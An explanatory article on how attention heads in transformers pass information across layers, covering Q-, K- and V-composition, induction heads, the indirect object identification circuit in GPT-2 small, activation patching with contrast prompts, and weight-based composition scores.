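# How attention heads relay information across layers in transformers, and how to test it

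## How attention heads pass information between layers

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, scores each token that might come next. Most of its parts work on one position at a time, but attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these heads, and a prediction often depends on several in sequence, with one head writing information that another uses many layers later. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable computations, trace these sequences and test whether the model depends on them.

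### The residual stream

The model starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

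In each layer, the attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them, reads the vector at each position separately and adds its result at that same position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

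Layers and heads both count from zero here, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Write $x_i^{(0)}$ for the embedding at position $i$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add there. The vector that reaches layer 9 is then

$$x_i^{(9)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{8}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The output of a head in layer 3 is one of the terms in this sum, so layers 4 to 8 don't need to forward it. Head 9.6 multiplies the whole sum by its weight matrices, and because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, it multiplies the layer 3 term just as it would if the two layers were adjacent. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights "virtual weights", and any two layers have them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) relies on the same property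 when it treats the model as a graph with a connection from every component to every component downstream of it.

In a stream with only four numbers, a head in layer 3 might add (0, 0, 2, 0), and layers 4 to 8 together might add (1, −3, 0, 5). If head 9.6 reads only the third number, it gets exactly the 2 from layer 3. If layer 6 had also added (0, 0, −2, 0), the two would cancel and head 9.6 would get nothing. Real models may erase some information this way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of it in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

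One complication is that the model normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before each block reads the stream. Nearly all of this can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, except the division by the vector's spread. That division scales every term by the same factor, so the layer 3 term stays in the sum but becomes smaller after normalization as later layers make the whole vector larger.

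### One head, two operations

An attention head at position $i$ uses one set of weights to determine which earlier positions to take information from, and another to determine what to take from them.

The QK circuit covers the "which". The head multiplies the stream at position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

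$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

Here $d_{head}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A softmax over the allowed positions converts the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The table of these weights for all pairs of positions is the head's attention pattern.

The OV circuit covers the "what". The head multiplies the stream at each position $j$ by a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

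$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Both combined matrices are large (768 by 768 in GPT-2 small) but have low rank, because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. A head therefore reads from a small part of the stream and writes to a small part of it.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still uses the same split, with one change for modern models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the stream contains position information from the start. Most recent models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each head by an amount that depends on position. Their QK circuit therefore varies with the distance between the two tokens, and the stream receives no position vector at the start.

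### Query, key and value composition

A head reads the stream three times, for its query, its keys and its values, and an earlier head can alter any of these readings. Elhage and colleagues named the cases accordingly:

- **Q-composition**: the earlier head wrote at position $i$, where the later head is gathering information, and changes the later head's query.
- **K-composition**: the earlier head wrote at position $j$, from which the later head might gather information, and changes the key there. Position $j$ then draws more or less attention.
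- **V-composition**: the earlier head wrote at position $j$ and changes what the later head copies from it.

A single write at $j$ can do the last two at once. Path expansion separates the effects by expanding the product of the layers into a sum with one term for each path through the model. The expansion is exact for a model with only attention heads, if we ignore normalization.

Take an earlier head, marked 1, and a later head, marked 2. The later head reads the original stream plus what the earlier head added:

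$$h^{2}_i = \sum_j A^{2}_{ij} W^{2}_{OV}\Big(x_j + \sum_k A^{1}_{jk} W^{1}_{OV}\, x_k\Big)$$

Multiplying out gives

$$h^{2}_i = \sum_j A^{2}_{ij} W^{2}_{OV}\, x_j \;+\; \sum_k \big(A^{2}A^{1}\big)_{ik}\, W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}\, x_k$$

The left-hand sum is the later head acting alone. The right-hand sum has the form of a single attention head, called a virtual attention head, with pattern $A^2A^1$ and weight matrix $W^2_{OV}W^1_{OV}$. Each row of its pattern sums to 1, and no position receives anything from a later one. Suppose the later head at position 5 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 3, and the earlier head at position 3 puts 0.9 of its attention on position 1. This path contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the virtual head's attention from position 5 to position 1, even if neither real head attends directly from 5 to 1. Similarly, two heads that each attend one token back combine into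 a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the same expansion to the logits. With one head in each of two layers, the logits are a sum of four terms, one for each path from the embedding to the unembedding: direct, through the earlier head, through the later head, and through both heads (the V-composition term).

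For queries and keys one has to expand the attention score instead. With $h_i$ and $h_j$ for what the earlier head wrote at the two positions, and leaving out the scaling, the later head's score is

$$(x_i + h_i)^T W_{QK} (x_j + h_j) = x_i^T W_{QK} x_j + h_i^T W_{QK} x_j + x_i^T W_{QK} h_j + h_i^T W_{QK} h_j$$

The four terms on the right correspond to no composition, Q-composition, K-composition, and both together. Their sum does not reduce to a combined head because it goes through the softmax, where equal increases in a score have unequal effects. If a head spreads its attention evenly over four positions and K-composition raises one score by 3, the weight on that position goes from 0.25 to 0.87. Raising the score by another 3 only takes the weight to 0.99. Each increase also reduces the weight on the other three positions.

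V-composition also differs from Q- and K-composition in what reaches the later head's output. If one records all attention patterns and reruns the model with every head forced to use its recorded pattern, V-composition still appears in the equations as a linear term carrying the earlier head's content onward. The effects of Q- and K-composition are contained in the fixed numbers $A^2_{ij}$. In Q- and K-composition, what the earlier head wrote affects which position the later head copies from, but the copied content can be entirely different.

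Because MLPs are nonlinear, this algebra can't multiply a path through them, so in a full model the expansion covers only the paths that run through heads alone. Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat each MLP's output as a separate term in the final sum. Researchers still use the expansion of attention scores. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies it to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using context on both sides. The analysis used models converted to run without normalization, so that the stream would split cleanly into additive parts.

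### The induction pair

The smallest well-understood indirect route consists of two heads that continue repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A next appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the two heads continue with "sat". Counting from 0, with each word and the full stop as one token, the first "cat" is at position 1, "sat" at position 2, and the second "cat" at position 8.

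First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it copies the identity of "cat" into the residual stream. The vector there now encodes both the current token, "sat", and the previous one, "cat".

In a later layer, the induction head at position 8 forms a query from "cat". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 also represents "cat". The query and key match, so the head attends to position 2, the word after the earlier "cat". It does not attend to the earlier "cat" itself, at position 1, because the key there represents the preceding token, "The". The head's OV circuit then copies "sat" from position 2 to position 8 and raises the logit for "sat".

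K-composition links the two heads. The previous-token head copies the identity of "cat" from position 1 to position 2, where the induction head uses it to find the match but does not copy it onward. Someone who looked only at what reaches the output would find "sat", which the induction head delivers, but would miss the previous-token head.

A head in the first layer cannot do this alone. Its key at position 2 comes from the embedding of "sat", which contains nothing about "cat". *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that one transformer layer cannot implement the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key became an adjustable mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads, and their predictions improve little as the context gets longer. With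 the mixed keys, one-layer models did gain that improvement, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. So in small models, the improvement depended on having keys that contain the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues did not conclude that induction explains most such improvement in large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

A different wiring can produce the same behaviour, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both wirings. In the alternative, a duplicate-token head at position 8 attends to the earlier "cat" and copies its position, "1", into the stream. This position is a pointer, which encodes where a token is rather than what it is. The induction head shifts the pointer forward by one to form a query for position 2, attends there, and copies "sat". The two heads are now linked by Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues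 reported evidence of this version in GPT-2, but the models they trained themselves could not use it because they never add positions to the stream.

In both versions the later head attends from position 8 to position 2 and promotes "sat". Only the earlier head differs. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its attention pattern and output on repeated random tokens, so the label alone doesn't identify which earlier head supplies the match.

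Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model used K-composition with a single previous-token head. They later found a software bug in that measurement, and the corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Other tasks use other combinations of Q-, K- and V-composition. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with two layers and one head in each. The model sees three names, two of them the same, and has to give the name that occurs once, so the answer to "John Mary Mary" is "John". Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's query, key or value input, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition.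 The model needs the query and value links together, so the drops add up to far more than 100% and can't be read as each link's share of the work. A fall of 100% is also worse than guessing among the six names in the vocabulary, which suggests that the second head, without its usual query, settled on a wrong name. The model is tiny, with an eight-dimensional stream and 60 training sequences, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger models, but the experiment does show a single pair of heads composing in more than one way at once.

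### How many routes there are

The induction pair was comparatively easy to find in a two-layer model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. There are 66 ways to choose two layers and 12 × 12 ways to choose a head from each, so it has 9,504 ordered pairs of an earlier and a later head. It also has 220 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 380,160 chains of three heads in different layers. Each link can run through the query, the key or the value, so the pairs give 28,512 possible connections and the three-head chains, which have two links each, give about 3.4 million. A chain of any length can use one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer, which makes 13 options per layer and 13¹² chains, or about 23 trillion.

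The choice of token positions multiplies the count again. In the nine-token sentence about the cat, a two-head virtual route that ends at the last token has 45 possible combinations of the position where it starts and the position where it changes heads.

GPT-2 small is also a small model by current standards. The models Li and Subramani studied have between 234 (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B) heads and MLPs. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which gives 645,120 pairs of heads in different layers and about 234 million three-head chains.

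Most of these routes go unused. A head typically reads from and writes to between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's dimensions, so one head can easily write to a part of the stream that another doesn't read, and the two never interact. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, found that virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer model, though they suspected that larger models might use them more.

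## Stating a claimed route exactly

GPT-2 small has 380,160 possible three-head chains, so it is easy to find one that fits a plausible story. A claim about a route therefore has to be specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong. "Head 8.6 passes information about the repeated name to head 9.9" is too loose because it doesn't specify which information, at which token, through which input, or with what effect on the output. Almost any result would be compatible with it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the same criticism of statements such as "this head is an induction head". They are meaningful, but a sceptic can't tell from the statement alone whether the researcher found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise.

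### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which requires picking the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object and John is the subject. They attributed most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Researchers still use these heads as a test bed. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses them to check a result on a model, a task and a set of head roles that other researchers had chosen.

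Counting from 0, with each word and the comma as one token, "Mary" is at position 1, the first "John" at 3, the second "John" at 9 and the final "to" at 13. The model predicts the next word from the stream at position 13. Wang and colleagues claimed that the information gets there as follows:

1. At position 9, Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the earlier "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) supply similar information by attending to "went", the word after the earlier "John", where Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already written "John".
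2. At position 13, S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to position 9 and copy this information to the last position. The S stands for subject.
3. Also at position 13, Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) use the copied information in their queries. They attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", copy "Mary" and raise its logit.

The chain uses all three kinds of composition. The Previous Token Heads change the induction heads' keys, the heads at position 9 change the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and the S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Mover Heads' queries. "Mary" itself moves only once, from position 1 to position 13. The relay heads carry information about "John", the name to avoid.

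Three of the other heads are weaker versions of the Duplicate Token and induction heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over if an experimenter removes the regular Name Mover Heads.

### The parts of a claim

Here is one route from this circuit, written out as a claim:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
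| Sender | Duplicate Token Head 3.0, writing at position 9 |
| Relay head | S-Inhibition Head 8.6, copying from position 9 to position 13 |
| Input of the relay head | Value |
| Receiver | Name Mover Head 9.9, at position 13 |
| Input of the receiver | Query |
| Information carried | The position of the earlier "John" |
| Behaviour affected | A higher score for "Mary" than for "John" |
| Prompts covered | Two names, one of them repeated, in fixed templates |

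This claim is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues made about classes of heads. Their account could be right even if this particular chain of three heads carried very little information.

Changing one row can reverse the prediction. Wang and colleagues reported that the two Duplicate Token Heads also influenced the S-Inhibition Heads through their keys, apparently in the opposite direction. A claim that 3.0 "affects" 8.6 would cover both connections, and an experiment that changed both at once might find that their effects partly cancel.

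The last row also matters, because a component can behave differently on other text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the set of prompts as part of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order, and filled them with names from a list of 100. When they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name too ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the standard prompts. A second mention of "John" in the same place caused no such increase. Evidence from the standard prompts therefore can't support a claim about all sentences with an indirect object.

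*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes much the same requirements in its instructions to an agent that automates this work. Each hypothesis must specify what a component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes downstream. If an earlier hypothesis failed, the agent must explain why before proposing another.

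### Contrast prompts

To test the claim, an experimenter replaces the sender's output with its output on another prompt, called the contrast prompt. The experiment can detect only information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of contrast prompt determines what it tests.

Wang and colleagues kept the template and its grammar but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This removes the original names and the repetition of one of them, so the position of the earlier mention is also lost. All the names are single tokens, so every word in the contrast prompt lines up with its counterpart in the original.

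If the contrast prompts are too similar to the original, the replacement retains information it should remove. Suppose head 3.0's output is replaced with its average over many ordinary prompts of the same task. Every prompt contains a repeated name, so the average still encodes that a name is repeated. If the template and the order of the names are also fixed, the earlier mention is always at the same position, and the average encodes that position too. The head would look unimportant because the replacement works almost as well. For this reason, Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template.

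Exchanging the two names everywhere would hide the route completely. The prompt becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John", but the repeated name is still at positions 3 and 9. If head 3.0 writes only a pointer to position 3, its output is the same on both prompts, so swapping one output for the other does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list this contrast as one that traces the identity of the indirect object but not its position.

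The choice also changes results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to the other name and then restored the heads' original outputs one at a time. Only one of the three Name Mover Heads stood out when they measured the effect by logit difference. When they instead changed the first two names to random ones, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, use the same task to argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether such a disagreement comes from the model's mechanism or just from what each contrast leaves unchanged.

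Random noise is a poor substitute for a contrast prompt, because it can damage the receiver as well as remove the information. Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in normal prompts. After noise was added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values brought back the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. An experimenter who used only noise could wrongly conclude that the S-Inhibition Heads carry only half of the information the Name Mover Heads use.

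The three-name contrast changes several things at once, so a large effect shows that the route carries something the model needs but doesn't show what. Filling in the "information carried" row requires further, narrower contrasts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and wide ones for confirming a whole circuit.

### Logit difference

The behaviour also needs a number. For this task, it is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one:

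$$Y = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the sentence can also continue with words other than names.

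The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a head that promotes names in general after "gave a drink to". Logits are also nearly additive in what the components write to the residual stream, unlike probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes it hard to detect heads that push an answer down when that answer is already unlikely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the model gave the original answer a probability of 0.0005. The two Negative Name Mover Heads could barely lower it further, so they went undetected with probability but were detected with logit difference.

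An intervention that damages the model indiscriminately may still raise the logit difference, by lowering the wrong name's logit more than the right one's. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. Averaging can also hide opposite effects. If an intervention raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the mean doesn't change.

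### Total, direct and indirect effect

Replacing the sender's output can change the prediction directly, through the logits that the unembedding computes from that output, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. The definitions below follow *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which adapted them from causal inference.

Let $z$ be the sender's output on the original prompt and $z'$ its output on the contrast prompt. $M(z)$ stands for everything the later heads write when the sender's output is $z$, and $Y(z, M)$ for the resulting logit difference. Everything before the sender stays as it was on the original prompt. Then

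$$\text{Total effect} = Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y(z', M(z)) - Y(z, M(z))$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y(z, M(z')) - Y(z, M(z))$$

Measuring the direct effect means holding the later heads' outputs at their original values. Measuring the indirect effect means letting those heads respond to the change in the sender while holding the sender's own contribution to the output at its original value. A claim about one route needs a narrower quantity, in which only the relay's chosen input receives $z'$ and everything after the relay responds normally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relate this kind of intervention to what Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

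Take an invented sender and relay, both writing at the last position:

| Run | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.5 | |
| Sender replaced, later heads respond | 1.0 | −2.5 (total effect) |
| Sender replaced, later heads fixed | 3.3 | −0.2 (direct effect) |
| Only the relay's input changed | 1.6 | −1.9 (indirect effect through this relay) |

The sender has a large total effect but a very small direct effect. The route through the relay alone produces a drop 76% as large as the total effect.

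The direct effect and the effect through the relay add up to −2.1, which leaves 0.4 of the total unexplained. Other heads may have carried the rest, or the effects may not be additive. It would help to do one more run in which all the later heads respond to $z'$ but the sender's direct contribution stays at $z$. If the score is 1.2, the full indirect effect is −2.3. Adding the direct effect gives the total of −2.5, so the missing 0.4 came from later heads outside the tested route. If the score is again 1.6, the other heads added nothing overall, and the 0.4 appears only when the direct and indirect changes happen together.

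These interactions can occur because the softmax, the MLPs and the normalization are nonlinear. Suppose two relays carry the same information and a later component adds 2 to the score if it receives at least one copy. Changing either relay alone has no effect, but changing both lowers the score by 2. If the component instead needs both copies, changing either relay alone lowers the score by 2, and so does changing both, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

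How far real models depart from additivity has to be measured. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 and were surprised to find that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This result covers one behaviour in older models, so it is no reason to assume additivity elsewhere.

A total effect of zero doesn't rule out a sender either. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, one component contributes $u$ to the output, and a second contributes $u$ only when the first is missing. Removing the first component has a direct effect of $-u$ but a total effect of zero.

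Only attention heads move information between positions. In the running example, head 3.0 writes at position 9, so it can affect the prediction at position 13 only through later heads. We therefore know before any experiment that its direct effect on that prediction is exactly zero.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. McGrath and colleagues hold the later MLPs fixed when they measure a direct effect. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond and fix only the heads, which is the convention here. Vig and colleagues change the prompt ("she" becomes "he") and treat the head as the intermediary. Their "indirect effect" is the change in the output when that head alone takes its value from the changed prompt, which is the head's total effect under the definitions above. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses "indirect effect" in a similar way.

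### Deciding in advance what would refute it

The last part of a claim is the result that would count against it. If a route matters, changing it should lower the score, and if it is the only route that matters, changing everything else should leave the score alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test the second prediction by running the contrast prompt through every path claimed to be unimportant. They measure how far the output moves on each prompt, regardless of direction, and average the result. To get the proportion explained, they divide this average by the average movement when every path gets the contrast prompt, then subtract the result from 1. If the two averages are 0.7 and 3.5, the claim explains 80%.

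The experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the result. With the invented numbers above, a claim that the relay route accounts for at least half of the total effect passes, and a claim of at least 90% fails. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues that setting the threshold beforehand prevents researchers from quietly weakening a failed claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes a small pilot to estimate how much data a test will need, so that researchers can register both the claim and the amount of data in advance, as in clinical trials.

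Few papers seem to work this way. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found no full falsifiability test in any of them, though three had partial ones. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it. The verdict also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, who set numerical criteria for their circuit and reported that it failed the most demanding test. Lin and Liu's list of assumptions behind patching experiments is more useful here. One assumption is that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, but in this task it can. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A claim that removing head 9.9 must lower the score by a certain amount could therefore fail even if the route through 9.9 is real, unless the claim also specifies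 how the backup heads may respond.

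## Finding connected heads from the weights

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between an earlier head's output and a later head's query, key or value. Testing them all by experiment takes many runs of the model, and the results hold only for the prompts used. Comparing the heads' weights is a quicker first step and needs no prompts. A head's matrices determine which directions of the residual stream it can read from and write to, so a researcher can calculate how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with those the later head reads from.

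### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. It multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's matrix and measures how large the product is. With 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one, the scores for Q-, K- and V-composition are

$$\frac{\|W^{2\,T}_{QK} W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^{2}_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad \frac{\|W^{2}_{QK} W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^{2}_{QK}\|_F\,\|W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}, \qquad \frac{\|W^{2}_{OV} W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}{\|W^{2}_{OV}\|_F\,\|W^{1}_{OV}\|_F}$$

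The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the two individual matrices stops a head from scoring highly just because its weights are large. The transpose in the Q-composition score makes the product use the query side of the QK matrix instead of the key side.

Two unrelated heads still score above zero. The squared score is an average of the squared cosines between each direction head 1 writes and each direction head 2 reads, with stronger directions weighted more. In a stream of $d$ numbers, the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$, so random heads score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it from the scores.

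The score can't exceed 1, but real heads are unlikely to come close. If one head writes exactly the 64 directions that another reads, all with equal strength, the score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, so the useful range for such heads is quite narrow.

The score also has no sign, so a large K-composition score indicates that the earlier head's output can change the later head's attention a lot, but not whether that output attracts or repels attention. In an induction head, a match between the current token and the token before the attended position must increase attention. Elhage and colleagues tested this separately by calculating the eigenvalues of the K-composition term. These were overwhelmingly positive, which means that matching tokens raise the attention score on average. This was evidence for the induction mechanism that a large composition score alone wouldn't provide.

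### The two-layer result and its correction

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues at first saw only the K-composition between a previous-token head and the induction heads, because of a bug in the library that calculated the scores. To save computation, the library moved a matrix from the front of a product to the back. This is allowed for the trace and the eigenvalues, which are (apart from extra zeros) the same for $AB$ and $BA$, but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, if

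$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $AB$ is zero, but $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. For K-composition, the library should have calculated the norm of $W_Q^{2\,T} W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1$. It calculated the norm of a reordered product instead, such as $W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1 W_Q^{2\,T}$.

The reordered product measures only how far the later head builds its query from the same information that the earlier head moved into the key. An induction head and a previous-token head have this relationship, because both the query and the key represent a token's identity. The bug therefore highlighted their connection and filtered out others, such as the one from the head that attends to the last several tokens.

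### Why the score fails in GPT-2 small

Even the correct formula gives poor results in a larger model. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to pairs of heads from the indirect object identification circuit, such as Duplicate Token Head 3.0 with S-Inhibition Head 7.9, and 7.9 with Name Mover Head 9.9. Wang and colleagues had already shown by experiment that these heads interact, but the pairs' composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random pairs. The paper also cites work by Singh and colleagues that found the score very noisy in larger models.

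A toy case shows how this can happen. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be three perpendicular directions in the stream. The earlier head writes $e_1$ with strength 10 and $e_2$ with strength 1. The later head reads $e_2$ with strength 1 and $e_3$ with strength 5. They connect only through $e_2$, so the norm of the product is 1 × 1 = 1, and the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{1^2+5^2}} = \frac{1}{10.05 \times 5.10} \approx 0.02$$

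In a stream of 768 numbers, this is below the random level of 0.036, even though the later head reads $e_2$ perfectly. The strong directions $e_1$ and $e_3$ increase the denominator but play no part in the connection.

A single shared direction barely changes the score, even when each head uses all its directions with equal strength. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions, share exactly one, and are otherwise random relative to each other. The shared direction accounts for one of the 4,096 pairs in the average, so the score rises only from 0.036 to 0.039.

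In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found the same dominance of strong directions in GPT-2 small. In most of the highest-scoring pairs of heads, about 10 to 100 of the 4,096 pairs of directions made up most of the squared score. They also found that the norms of the OV matrices grow with depth, while those of the QK matrices are largest in layer 0 and then shrink. The V-composition score tended to be lower for pairs with larger norms (a rank correlation of −0.39), even though dividing by the norms should remove such differences, so comparing scores across layers is risky.

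### Splitting a head into components

Merullo and colleagues repaired the score by splitting each head into parts with singular value decomposition. This standard method writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each piece of an OV matrix reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$ with strength $s_i$, its singular value. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the $u_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 pieces, one for each of its dimensions. Merullo and colleagues call them components and number them from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6.

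We can then compute a composition score for each component. In the toy case, the $e_2$ component scores 1 / (1 × 5.10) ≈ 0.20, ten times the score of the whole matrix. In the example with 64 equal directions, the shared component scores 0.125 instead of 0.039.

In the real model, 8.6.2 composes with the queries of 9.9 far more strongly than the other components of head 8.6 do, scoring five standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other three S-Inhibition Heads also have one dominant component each. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 has two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which compose with the values of the S-Inhibition Heads. These results support both links of the route from 3.0 through 8.6 to 9.9, although the whole-matrix score couldn't reliably detect either.

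Merullo and colleagues also tested the method on an example of K-composition, Previous Token Head 4.11 with induction head 5.5, and found no dominant component. One possible reason is that an induction head has to match any of thousands of tokens, which probably takes many directions in the residual stream, whereas "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name" fits on a single direction. The result concerns only this kind of pair, so it doesn't show that K-composition never uses a narrow channel.

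### Deleting a component

A high score means only that two heads could communicate. To test whether they do, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero, rebuilt the head's weights from the remaining components, and ran the edited model on indirect object prompts. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score ranges from 1, when all of the head's attention is on the correct name, to −1, when all of it is on the wrong one.

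Deleting the component with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, except for head 7.3, which showed little change. These reductions are small, but each edit removed only one of the 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work.

Merullo and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, keeping only one component in each S-Inhibition Head. The average inhibition score was about 0.7 in the unedited model. It was still 0.3 when they kept the best-composing component, but only 0.04 when they kept the component with the largest singular value. So, as in the toy case, the directions these heads write to most strongly are not the ones that guide head 9.9.

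Deleting a component changes the input to every later part of the model, not just head 9.9. An edit to 7.9 could affect 9.9 through a head in layer 8. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the component matters for the receiver's attention, but it doesn't isolate the direct connection between the two heads. Merullo and colleagues also steered the model along these channels, which tests what information they carry.

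They found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, another small language model. Path patching had identified 6.6 as an inhibition head that affects mover head 9.5, and they found that head 6.6 acts mainly through one component, 6.6.2. Induction head 4.11 composes strongly with that component's values.

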